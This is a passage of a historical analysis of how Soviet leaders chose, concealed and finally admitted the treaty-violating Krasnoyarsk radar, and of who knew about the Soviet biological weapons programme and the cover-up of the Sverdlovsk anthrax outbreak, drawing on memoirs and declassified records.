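Votintsev's account appears in *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"), a volume for the centenary of his birth. He seems to have written it in the early 1990s, since he describes the former Soviet republics as new neighbours that were cutting off the remaining radar projects. The Air Defence Forces' research institute studied and modelled possible sites and proposed either Norilsk, in the Arctic, or Yakutsk, in eastern Siberia. Yakutsk did not have enough electricity. The managers of Norilsk's giant mining and metals combine promised to help,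 but building materials and equipment would have had to be shipped round by sea, which raised the cost.

The Ministry of Radio Industry included Yeniseysk on its list of possible sites. Votintsev says his people rejected it immediately because it was about 3,000 kilometres from the sea border, and the treaty required a warning radar to be near the border and face outward.

Norilsk would not have fully solved the problem either, since it lies a few hundred kilometres from the Arctic coast and the treaty did not say how wide the "periphery" was. But the Pechora radar was also a few hundred kilometres inland, and Washington chose to make Krasnoyarsk the major dispute. A radar at Norilsk would have looked largely over the Arctic Ocean and would have been far easier to justify under the treaty.

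Ogarkov, by then chief of the General Staff, considered the question several times. Votintsev, who admired him as cultured and reasonable, writes that he was astonished when Ogarkov rejected Norilsk and insisted on Yeniseysk. Ogarkov had the support of Nikolai Shestopalov, the deputy defence minister for construction, who would have been responsible for building in the Arctic.

Officers of the General Staff then suggested classifying the station as a satellite-tracking post called OS-3. The label was shrewd because OS-1, near Irkutsk, and OS-2, at Balkhash, had radars that tracked satellites, while warning stations such as Murmansk and Pechora had the prefix RO. But OS-1 and OS-2 had also acquired early-warning radars by the 1970s, so the prefix was a poor guide to what a station did.

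The argument ended at a large meeting where, according to *Зона ответственности*, Ustinov announced that anyone in the Air Defence Forces who objected to Yeniseysk again would lose his post.

Savel'yev and Detinov give a milder version, which Krepon quotes on Arms Control Wonk. In their account, Ustinov and the General Staff "tipped" the balance towards Krasnoyarsk after long discussion, and the economic argument decided the matter. Norilsk had brutal weather, and Krepon, summarising their case, adds that it lacked the infrastructure for such a project. That seems too strong, because Norilsk was built around one of the country's largest industrial enterprises, though it was certainly hard to supply. Savel'yev and Detinov also write that nobody could have imagined the "serious political complications" to come.

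The accounts agree on the alternatives, the people who decided and the importance of cost. They differ on whether anyone raised the treaty as an objection. Detinov was a general who had spent his career in the system that produced the decision, and his account of an honest economic calculation with unforeseeable results reflects well on his former colleagues. Votintsev wrote after Moscow had admitted the violation, when every officer connected with the radar had reason to remember having opposed it.

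Votintsev also wrongly claims that American satellites recorded progress at the site practically every day. According to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's then-secret report *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), American analysts first identified the radar in July 1983. They estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier, in about the first half of 1981.

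Votintsev is more reliable on meetings in his own ministry. He had no obvious reason to blame Ogarkov, whom he praises, and his account explains why the General Staff presented a warning radar as a satellite station, which Savel'yev and Detinov's account leaves unclear. The General Staff would not have needed to do so if the choice had been only about money. However, Votintsev is the only source for Ustinov's threat, and the Soviet records that might confirm it are not available.

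Votintsev gives no dates. Ogarkov became chief of the General Staff in January 1977, and the government approved the plan in September 1979, so the meetings about the site probably took place between those dates. Ustinov's threat could have come later, if officers were still complaining when construction was about to start.

### Was it meant for a nationwide missile defence?

The Reagan administration was right that the radar broke the treaty, but some of its officials also suspected that Moscow had built it as a first step towards a nationwide missile defence. Such a defence needs interceptors, launchers and large radars, and the radars take longest to build. A country that quietly finished its radars first could add the rest quickly and be well ahead before its rival could respond. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that radars of this kind formed "the foundation" of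 any territorial defence, and his department described the one at Krasnoyarsk as a possible "long lead time element".

*C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986), a New York Times report, showed that the CIA was more cautious. Lawrence Gershwin, its national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, told Congress that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars, which would direct interceptors, but that this did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide system. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, wrote that such radars were easy to attack and might malfunction when nuclear explosions disturbed the atmosphere. His analysts disagreed among themselves about how useful the radar would be for battle management.

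The physical evidence suggests that the Krasnoyarsk radar was built for early warning. The National Photographic Interpretation Center compared photographs of it with those of other Soviet radars. Its receiver was the same size as the receivers of the other new warning radars, and its transmitter was the same size as the one at Balkhash. Both faces leaned back by 20 degrees, as they did on the other warning radars. That angle let the older Hen House models follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it. The radars that managed the defence of Moscow leaned back by 25 degrees, and the big new one at Pushkino, north of the city, by 30.

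The angle also counts against the Soviet cover story. Krasnoyarsk had only a 20-degree face, whereas the Hen House radars that Washington thought were mainly for satellites had faces at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, which together covered the sky from near the horizon to almost overhead.

The Daryal's wavelength also made it a poor choice for guiding interceptors during a nuclear war. Podvig gives the Daryal a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres and the older Moscow radars about 10 centimetres. The radar at Pushkino uses an even shorter wavelength. Shorter waves locate an object more precisely and pass more easily through air that a nuclear explosion has ionised. The Pushkino radar also has four faces and can look in every direction, while the Krasnoyarsk radar had one and could cover only its own sector.

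The radar faced a gap in the Soviet warning system's coverage. American photo analysts measured its direction as 40 degrees east of north and noted that it would fill the gap. The subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) begins "Closing the Final Gap in Coverage". So by the mid-1980s Washington had evidence, some of it produced by its own analysts, for the explanation that Soviet insiders later gave.

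The theory of a nationwide defence is harder to dismiss, because the radar could have helped such a defence and the Soviet Union had worked on one before. According to Gavrilin, officials considered several nationwide schemes in 1967 and rejected them because the technical case was too weak. The missile defence research package of July 1985 came almost six years after the decision to build at Yeniseysk, and nothing in the accounts by Votintsev, Savel'yev or Detinov suggests that anyone argued for the site because it would help a nationwide defence. The lawful radar at Pechora could also have passed on tracking data, so that ability does not explain why Moscow put this one inland.

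The Soviet Union had a legal alternative. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* reported at the time that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job without breaking the treaty, and that nobody in the United States knew why the Soviet Union had built a huge one in the middle of Siberia. An obvious explanation is that one radar inland was cheaper than two on a remote coast, which fits Shestopalov's support for Yeniseysk.

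Russia's later behaviour fits it too. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, so the border rule no longer applied when Russia brought a new Voronezh early-warning radar into service near Yeniseysk, in the same district, in 2017. Sputnik's *Plugging the Air Defense 'Gorbachev Gap'* (2017), from a state news agency, presented it as filling the hole that Gorbachev had left. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that radars of this type can detect missiles up to 6,000 kilometres away. This does not prove what Soviet officials intended in 1979, but it would have been odd for Russia to put a warning radar there if the location were useful only for missile defence.

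### Central choice or momentum?

The choice of site fits the definition of central choice, because a top leader approved it and very probably knew that it broke the treaty. Ustinov, a full member of the Politburo, had chaired the Big Five while Soviet negotiators worked on the ABM Treaty, so he almost certainly knew about its limits on radars. If Votintsev is right, Ustinov had also just heard the objection from the officers best placed to make it. Ogarkov knew the subject firsthand from the first round of SALT, which produced the treaty.

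Ustinov probably did not believe that the satellite label made the radar legal, though he might have, since Agreed Statement F does contain an exception for space tracking. The Air Defence Forces had asked for a warning radar to close a gap in coverage, and the officers who proposed the label knew this. In Votintsev's telling, they argued that the station could be counted as a satellite post, which suggests that they chose the classification for convenience. A minister confident of his legal position could also have answered the objection, but Ustinov threatened the people who raised it.

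Ustinov seems to have wanted a cheaper radar and to have accepted a breach of the treaty to get it. There is no good evidence that he wanted to escape from the treaty as a whole. American officials who saw a grand plan were probably wrong about his aims, but they were right that a senior leader had decided on the violation.

Military-industrial momentum explains the earlier steps better. The Ministry of Radio Industry put Yeniseysk on its list although the site was plainly inland, the head of military construction preferred it, and the General Staff supplied a label. Votintsev mentions no diplomat at any of the meetings. But the service that would have operated the radar tried to block the choice and Ustinov overruled it, which distinguishes this case from the typical programme that nobody tried to stop. His years as an armaments minister may well have made him sympathetic to arguments about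 cost and schedule, but he made the decision as defence minister and a member of the Politburo.

It is much less clear that the rest of the leadership knew. Brezhnev was doing little serious work by then. He had signed the SALT II treaty with President Jimmy Carter in June 1979, three months before the government approved the radar plan, and the US Senate had not yet voted on the treaty. If the Politburo had properly discussed the risk, it would have had a strong reason to wait or to pay for Norilsk. More likely, Brezhnev and his colleagues approved a long list of radars and satellites in which Yeniseysk was one item.

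If that line of the plan called Yeniseysk a satellite-tracking station, Ustinov and the General Staff had told their own government the cover story before they told it to the Americans. If it called Yeniseysk an early-warning radar, anyone in the Politburo who remembered Article VI(b) could have seen the problem, and Gromyko, whose ministry had negotiated the treaty, should have been the first to see it.

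## Why did Moscow defend the radar until 1989?

Ustinov and Ogarkov, who by Votintsev's account had insisted on the site, were still in office when American analysts found the radar in July 1983. That year the two governments discussed it in Geneva at the Standing Consultative Commission, the body the ABM Treaty had created for such complaints. Soviet officials said the station would track objects in space, the label General Staff officers had suggested before construction began. Moscow kept to this explanation for six years.

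Ustinov knew the cover story was false. But he died in December 1984, and by July 1985 Gorbachev was leading the country and Shevardnadze had replaced Gromyko as foreign minister. The new leaders inherited the unfinished radar and the cover story. It is less clear when they learned the story was false, and Shevardnadze later claimed that finding out had taken years.

### Kataev's note

In November 1986 Gates, by then deputy director of the CIA, repeated the accusation about the radar in a speech in San Francisco. Kataev, deputy head of the Central Committee's defence department, went through the speech point by point in a reference note dated 24 December. The journalist Hoffman (2010) published several of Kataev's papers in English in *The Glasnost tours*, with the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents.

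In a few lines on the radar, Kataev wrote that building it "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because the antenna faced inland to cover the north-eastern direction from which missiles might come. He was admitting the radar's purpose as well as its position, since a satellite-tracking station has no missile threat to cover. He also recorded that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" that the station was for monitoring space and had disputed them, but he did not defend the explanations himself.

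The CIA had already reached the same view of the radar's purpose, so by the end of 1986 officials in Moscow and Washington privately agreed on it while still arguing about the radar in public.

The note proves that the party officials who supervised the defence industry knew about the breach by the end of 1986. It is weaker evidence that Gorbachev knew. Hoffman describes such papers as reference material for Kataev's superiors, but he does not identify who read this one. The most likely reader was Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the military-industrial complex.

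### The visit and the halt in construction

Soviet officials sometimes kept secrets even when they had nothing illegal to hide. On 7 February 1987 Velikhov, the physicist who had studied laser weapons for the VPK, suggested inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range where the Pentagon said the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The range had no such lasers, so a visit would have refuted the charge. Central Committee staff advised against it because the visitors would see how old the equipment was, and five days later Velikhov received a refusal. Some of the silence about Krasnoyarsk may have come from the same habit.

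Velikhov had more success with the radar, where the accusation was true. In early September 1987 he took three members of Congress, several of their staff, some journalists and Thomas Cochran, an American environmental scientist, to the site. They took more than a thousand photographs without being stopped. The Los Angeles Times reported that the construction looked shoddy to the visitors, and that the few Soviets who would discuss the radar in private called it an embarrassment. Its editorial writers wondered whether the tour was a tacit admission of a mistake.

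That is possible, but leaders who sincerely believed the radar was a satellite-tracking station would also have had good reason to show it to foreigners. The visit shows more clearly that the armed forces could not keep the Americans out of a secret site, even though the visitors were bound to photograph evidence of a violation.

On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantling. The Los Angeles Times later dated the halt to October 1988, which must be wrong, because Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, told reporters in July 1988 that work had stopped "last October" and that the moratorium was still in force. The newspaper may have confused the halt with Moscow's announcement in October 1988 that it was handing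 the radar to scientists.

### What six officials proposed in November 1987

A month after Gorbachev's offer, and shortly before he went to Washington to sign the INF Treaty, the Big Five sent the leadership a paper on American accusations about the ABM Treaty. The National Security Archive's English text is titled *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* and dated 21 November 1987. By then the commission had six signatories: Zaikov, Shevardnadze, the KGB chief Viktor Chebrikov, the defence minister Yazov, the VPK chairman Yuri Maslyukov, and Dobrynin, who had left the Washington embassy to become a Central Committee secretary.

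They reported that the Americans considered Krasnoyarsk an early-warning radar in an illegal position, and they did not argue that the Americans were mistaken. Nor did they mention satellites. They turned instead to two American radars, one already operating at Thule in Greenland and one under construction at Fylingdales in England, and described several bargains:

- Both countries could mothball the disputed radars and drop their claims.
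- The Soviet Union could suspend work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the United States did the same in Britain and agreed to talks about its radars.
- As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

The second bargain is odd because Gorbachev had already offered Shultz a year's halt without getting anything in return. The commission was presumably trying to bargain with an extension of that halt.

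Near the end of the paper, the signatories dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased and untrue, including the claim that the Soviet Union was laying the base for a nationwide defence. They did not dismiss the accusation about Krasnoyarsk. They never called the radar a violation either, so the paper is less candid than Kataev's note. But if the six signatories had believed the radar was a lawful satellite station, they would probably have told their own leaders so before offering to dismantle it.

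The complaint about Thule and Fylingdales had some legal substance, since neither radar stood on the edge of American territory. Washington answered that it had operated radars at both places before 1972 and could modernise them. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on talks in September 1988, Karpov pointed out that none of the five radars there in 1972 had been a phased array, and that the new ones far exceeded the treaty's power limit. He said they would have been legal in Connecticut. When Shevardnadze asked whether the Greenland radar was a phased array, Shultz said he could not describe it, and the national security adviser, Colin Powell, called the question irrelevant. Soviet diplomats may well have believed their argument, but an American breach in Greenland would not have made Krasnoyarsk legal, because the Siberian radar would still have been inland.

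### The bargaining of 1988

In July 1988 Karpov publicly offered the third bargain from the November paper: Moscow would dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. He no longer mentioned Thule or Fylingdales. His offer suggests that the leadership had adopted the commission's advice. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, Karpov also denied any violation and said the station was designed to track "space objects". His minister had signed the November paper eight months earlier. Karpov may have been following instructions, but by then the Foreign Ministry's leadership could not have made the denial in good faith.

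American officials had meanwhile recommended that Reagan declare the radar a material breach, a violation serious enough to entitle the United States to abandon the treaty. The two governments met in Geneva at the end of August to review how the treaty was working. The American diplomat Ifft (1988), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, wrote that Karpov first offered to tear the radar down in return for a joint statement about the treaty, but by the end claimed he had no authority to make the offer. In a message of 30 August, included in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, an American official also reported that Karpov had no instructions from Moscow authorising the radar's destruction. The review broke up the next day.

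On that last day Yuri Roslyakov, a Soviet negotiator, told Ifft privately that the radar was a "stupid mistake". Over lunch on 8 September he added that the people responsible were dead, though Ogarkov was in fact still alive. He also said that Moscow would not accept a solution that humiliated Gorbachev, who was not to blame. Ifft told him that Washington could not appear to make concessions in return for the correction of a violation. Roslyakov's candour makes it hard to believe that Soviet diplomats as a group were still waiting for the facts a year later, but they lacked permission to concede.

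Gorbachev then tried to present the concession as a gift, proposing in a speech in Krasnoyarsk in September 1988 to turn the radar into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze defended the plan to Shultz a few days later, at one point "with some emotion", and asked why anyone would destroy a building full of costly equipment that scientists could use. In that exchange he avoided saying that the radar was lawful. He invited Shultz to imagine that it was a violation, and suggested that visiting scientists could identify and remove any parts that broke the treaty. He was much less careful about Gomel, a city in Belarus where the Americans had complained about relocated radar components, and said flatly that they would find no violation there. Karpov came closer to an admission when he said that a new antenna would remove any concern about using the radar for early warning.

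Shultz still worried that the Soviet Union would get a head start on a nationwide defence. He did not mind what it put at Krasnoyarsk as long as no part of a phased-array radar remained.

On 27 September Karpov had breakfast in New York with William Burns, the head of the American arms control agency. Burns's record of the meeting, the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988), contains the best evidence that money and domestic resistance were delaying a settlement. Karpov said that the Soviet Union had spent "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" on the facility, that there was considerable opposition at home to dismantling any of it, and that the leadership wanted to recover as much as possible. He readily agreed that the decision to build it dated from Brezhnev's time. He proposed keeping the receiver for space research and removing only the face of the transmitting antenna,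 saying the radar could not work without it. Burns answered that both buildings had to be destroyed, because rebuilding the radar ought to take as long as starting from nothing.

Karpov may have been citing opposition at home to get better terms, as negotiators often do, but the proposal to keep half the radar is easier to explain if someone in Moscow really was worried about the money.

In October the government announced that it was transferring the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Its spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, again asked the United States to take similar measures at its radars in Greenland and Britain. Only a month earlier, Roslyakov had described that demand as essentially dropped. A West European ambassador told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*) that the issue had become a matter of "face", because the Americans were determined to extract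 an admission and the Russians equally determined not to give one.

Gorbachev sounded more relaxed when he met Reagan on Governors Island that December. He said he thought he had ended the problem by taking the radar from the military and giving it to the scientists. Shultz remarked that the interpreter had translated a word in Gorbachev's speech as "dismantle". According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the lunch, Gorbachev smiled, confirmed the translation and called it another victory for Shultz.

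### The admission and the four years

At a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989, Shevardnadze told James Baker, Shultz's successor, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the whole radar without conditions. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its START documents, the Soviet side also dropped its demand for a promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty, a demand that had delayed START. Two years earlier the Big Five had wanted that promise in exchange for dismantling the radar.

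Shevardnadze made the admission public on 23 October in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. He compared the station's size to the Egyptian pyramids and called it an "open violation" of the treaty. According to Hoffman, he explained the four-year delay by saying that the leaders had needed time "to get acquainted with the whole truth and the history about the station". Hoffman calls this dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 paper.

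The dates support Hoffman. Kataev wrote his note 17 months after Shevardnadze became foreign minister, and Shevardnadze signed the paper 11 months after that. Another 23 months passed before the speech. Even if he knew nothing when he took office and learned nothing from the note, the leadership spent nearly half of the four years trying to win concessions for a radar it had already considered dismantling.

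Shevardnadze might have replied that "the whole truth" included how Ustinov and the General Staff had chosen the site, which the paper did not discuss. He may have learned this late, but he did not need to know it to stop his ministry from calling an early-warning radar a satellite station.

Shevardnadze also had a political reason to say that old leaders had hidden the radar from new ones. In the same speech, he said that he and Gorbachev had learned of the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan from the radio and newspapers, because a few people had decided on it behind the party's back (excerpts in Shevardnadze, 1989, *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*). A few leaders could plausibly have started the radar the same way, since Shevardnadze was then only a candidate member of the Politburo, without a vote. But this cannot explain the decisions that he and Gorbachev made themselves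 after 1985.

### Misled, bargaining or protecting an investment?

Officials could have misled Gorbachev at first. He and Shevardnadze were new to military matters, and the cover story was already two years old. None of the radar papers Hoffman published records what anyone told Gorbachev. But the leaders could have found out easily, because Washington had been describing the problem since 1983, and Soviet officials had written candidly about secret laser and anti-satellite work in 1985. If Gorbachev did not know by the end of 1986, it was probably because he had not pressed anyone for an answer. After November 1987, ignorance no longer explains the conduct of the government as a whole, since the heads of all the main institutions had signed an offer to dismantle the radar.

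The ministries had an interest in the billion rubles, and they may have been behind the attempts to keep the receiver and the buildings, but they did not have a veto. Gorbachev stopped work in October 1987, and Yazov and Maslyukov, who represented the armed forces and the defence industry, both signed the paper that accepted dismantling as a last resort.

Deliberate bargaining best explains the last two years. The leadership wanted the ABM Treaty to survive because it restrained the Strategic Defense Initiative, and admitting the breach in 1987 would have helped Americans who wanted to get out of the treaty. Podvig (2013) concludes from the new documents, including Kataev's papers, that Reagan's programme seriously complicated arms control, and the radar is a good example. Moscow asked in turn for concessions on the American radars, a ten-year promise and a joint statement, but got none of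 them. When Shevardnadze admitted the breach, The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that he had removed an argument for American missile defence, as he no doubt intended.

The central leadership was therefore choosing to keep defending the radar from November 1987 at the latest. It had also chosen to do so under Ustinov, who was defending his own decision. The evidence is much thinner for the period between his death and Kataev's note, when the new leadership is as likely to have simply repeated what its officials had always said as to have knowingly lied.

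## Who knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme?

American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar within three years of the start of construction, but the biological weapons programme stayed hidden far longer because its laboratories could pass for vaccine plants and its largest organisation claimed to be civilian. Western governments had long suspected that Moscow was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in late October 1989, seventeen years after the convention was signed. Most people in the programme knew only their own part of it, which quickly narrows the search for whoever decided to break the treaty to a few officials in Moscow.

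### An expansion approved before the signature

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, and for most of that time no treaty banned owning them. In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own. Britain was proposing a treaty to ban them everywhere, which Moscow opposed until 1971 and then accepted. American and Soviet diplomats negotiated the final text and dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection.

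According to Leitenberg's 2014 statement to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, then ratified it in February 1975 and declared that it had no biological weapons.

The decision to expand therefore came a few months before the promise to disarm, and more than three years before the convention took effect. Leitenberg counts the violation from 1975. The Soviet Union would have done nothing wrong by starting a lawful programme before signing the treaty if it had then stopped, but it was still building institutes. A misunderstanding is unlikely, because the same leadership came round to the treaty and approved the expansion within a year.

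Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who had advised Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and defected in 1978, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention as a deliberate deception involving both Gromyko and the Defence Ministry. He wrote that the military saw no harm in a treaty without inspections. Shevchenko was not in the Politburo, and he published in the United States while Washington was accusing Moscow of cheating. But if he was right, Gromyko knew about this breach from the beginning, whereas nobody has shown that he knew in advance about the Krasnoyarsk radar.

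### A biochemist and a general

Most Soviet weapons began as a proposal from a design bureau. But *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits the expanded biological programme largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted money for modern genetics. Zilinskas and Leitenberg had earlier written a long history of the programme, drawing heavily on interviews with scientists who had worked in it.

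Soviet biology was backward because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose theories displaced genetics. Researchers could not work openly on genetics until Khrushchev fell in 1964. Ovchinnikov rose quickly in both the Academy of Sciences and the party, and in the early 1970s he became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. People credited him with saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal. Several of the scientists he interviewed said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons.

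Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov had sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, calling for a secret programme backed by the state as generously as the nuclear project had been. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy had told him what was in it.

Ovchinnikov also needed a customer in the armed forces, and he found one in Colonel General Yefim Smirnov, who had headed the Defence Ministry's biological directorate since 1954. Smirnov had run the army's medical service during the Second World War and then served as Stalin's health minister. By the late 1960s, some officials in the ministry thought that the directorate had achieved little and that growing nuclear forces made its work unnecessary. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably won them over by arguing that the Americans had only pretended to end their biological weapons programme, and had moved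 the research into universities and private companies.

Leitenberg reports that after November 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. He also found no mention of it in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but those papers are too late to settle the matter. KGB officers did tell scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were doing the same work. A Soviet leader who believed this had an excuse for breaking the treaty, but he would still have known that he was breaking it.

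### How far the evidence on approval goes

Zilinskas describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that gave high priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which would run the nominally civilian side of the programme. He is less consistent about who made the decision. He infers from Brezhnev's habits that the Politburo left it to the Defence Ministry and the General Staff, but later writes that "in the end the Politburo decided" to expand the programme. Both could be true if the General Staff settled the content and the leadership issued the order. In such cases, once Brezhnev let it be known that he favoured something, Soviet officials would say "there is an opinion", and the agencies carried it out without asking questions.

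All the documents from the time remain classified, according to Zilinskas, and the military officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny it. His witnesses came from Biopreparat, where even managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top. He relies on interviews with former Soviet officers, which BDM collected for the Pentagon, to describe the habits of Brezhnev's Politburo. He notes that the word "biological" never appears in BDM's two volumes.

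Zilinskas argues by analogy with missiles. The analogy works for budgets and institutes, but it is weaker for the decision to break a treaty, because this programme, unlike buying too many missiles, required lying to other governments. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to his defence minister, but he took a close interest in relations with Washington. Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev may have welcomed the programme as a way to reassure opponents of détente, and cites a 1971 remark to the Politburo, attributed to Brezhnev, about having to "string along with the capitalists for a while" as military programmes continued. If genuine, the remark shows his general attitude but not what he knew about the programme.

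There is better evidence that the leadership kept renewing the programme. In an interview that Zilinskas quotes, a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute praised Ovchinnikov for winning the party's support and mentioned three joint decrees of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. The director called the work a biosecurity programme, and a leader might have signed a decree believing that. But the 1981 and 1985 decrees came after the treaty had taken effect, so the programme did not continue from 1971 just because nobody in authority looked at it again.

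### Two halves of one programme

The General Staff abolished Smirnov's old directorate and created the 15th Directorate, which he led until he retired in 1985. In an earlier article, Zilinskas lists the new directorate's main sites as institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk and a test range on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea.

Biopreparat presented itself as a civilian organisation but reported to the 15th Directorate. It had institutes at Leningrad, Koltsovo, Obolensk and Lyubuchany and a large plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Pasechnik ran the Leningrad institute. The agriculture and health ministries had their own facilities, and Leitenberg puts the total at 40 to 50. The VPK seems to have had little say in the original decision, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the programme could not have survived without it.

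The organisers gave people different explanations depending on how much they could see. They told local residents and ordinary employees that an institute did civilian work, which was partly true. They told people who saw more that the military research was defensive, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. Officially, only holders of a special "F" clearance knew that the purpose was weapons. About 30 of the 4,200 employees at Koltsovo had this clearance.

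Knowledge of the convention was just as uneven. Scientists at the military institutes heard about it and were assured that the Americans were violating it. Pravda reported that the convention had entered into force but did not print the articles containing the ban. Biopreparat's scientists later maintained that nobody had told them about it. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, scorned such claims of innocence and thought only a child could have failed to see what the work was for. He may have been right, but scientists who guessed the truth had no say in whether the state complied with the convention.

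### Keeping the Sverdlovsk story

In the spring of 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, according to the National Security Archive. The victims had been downwind of a military institute. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. By 1986 the United States had protested many times, and emigrants were reporting that an accident at the institute had released a cloud of spores, according to an American memorandum, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk* (1986). The emigrants were right about the source. Researchers spent two years interviewing survivors, consulted Russian health records and traced the outbreak to the military site, according to the Moscow Times article *anthrax probe points to military lab*.

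After Pasechnik defected, officials in Moscow had to consider what to say next. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes papers from Kataev's files that record the argument over the following nine months.

According to a draft reference note dated 19 December 1989, senior officials had discussed how to answer questions about Sverdlovsk from abroad and at home, and had decided to keep saying that the outbreak had natural causes. The drafter nevertheless hinted that the military compound might have been involved. Officials therefore chose to keep the cover story ten years after the deaths, when Gorbachev's policy of openness was well established.

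On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed a small change in a draft Central Committee resolution, which it sent to fifteen people. Under the draft, Moscow would tell Western governments that it was investigating the accident and would exchange some information with the Americans about this and other biological questions. The ministry was not proposing a confession, and after a decade of firm denials, announcing an investigation would mostly have given Moscow more time.

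Yazov, the defence minister, objected on 10 January. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange with the Americans would contradict all the Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. Accurate information could have contradicted those statements only if they were false, so his second argument undermines his first. Yazov may only have meant that an exchange would look like an admission, but he was more probably warning his colleagues that the facts would expose earlier lies.

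Karpov, who had defended the radar in public in 1988 and was now a deputy foreign minister, gave way the next day. He called the disputed passage "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and it disappeared from the resolution. Two members of the Central Committee staff then complained that he should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. One of them was Kataev, who had written a candid note about the radar for his superiors in 1986. He seems to have thought that fifteen people were too many to be told this secret.

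On START, the party secretary Baklanov could take his objection to Gorbachev. On biological weapons, the Foreign Ministry abandoned its own proposal in less than a week, and Hoffman's account doesn't suggest that anyone took the dispute to Gorbachev. Shevardnadze could have done so. Hoffman counts him among the officials who knew about the concealment and actively discussed it.

### The protest of May 1990

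The British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. They told Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy, that their governments had information about a large secret biological weapons programme, and he took detailed notes. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but the reaction in the Kremlin on 15 May supports Hoffman's date of 14 May.

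The next day, at Gorbachev's request, Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, sent him and Shevardnadze a three-page letter in which he admitted a good deal. He said that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had twelve "recipes" and the means to use them. But he was selective about the programme's history and activities, included some false information and assured Gorbachev that the Americans were doing the same thing. Hoffman takes the letter as evidence that Soviet officials lied to each other and their president as well as to the rest of the world.

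Also on 15 May, Zaikov, Yazov, Shevardnadze, the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov and Aleksandr Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, submitted a note on the instructions for that week's talks with Baker. The Politburo approved it the next day, according to the minutes of the CPSU Politburo (1990). The officials guarding the secret were also helping to write the Soviet position for the talks. Senior diplomats now knew far more about Soviet weapons than Dobrynin had in the 1970s.

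On 17 May Baker and Shevardnadze drove to the monastery at Zagorsk, the town where the 15th Directorate had one of its institutes. Baker raised the biological weapons programme in the car and handed Shevardnadze a short paper. He recalled Shevardnadze answering that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Zaikov had written to Shevardnadze about the programme two days earlier, so Shevardnadze was pretending to be surprised unless he had not read the letter.

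Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director of Biopreparat, brought Karpov the formal reply to the protest, written by officials of Biopreparat and the VPK. Alibekov later defected to the United States and took the name Ken Alibek. By his account, Karpov said he knew what Alibekov did and that "none of what is written here is true". Karpov had good reason to be bitter after January, which makes the story believable, but it comes from Alibek. If it is accurate, the Foreign Ministry was passing on a cover story that its own senior negotiator knew was false.

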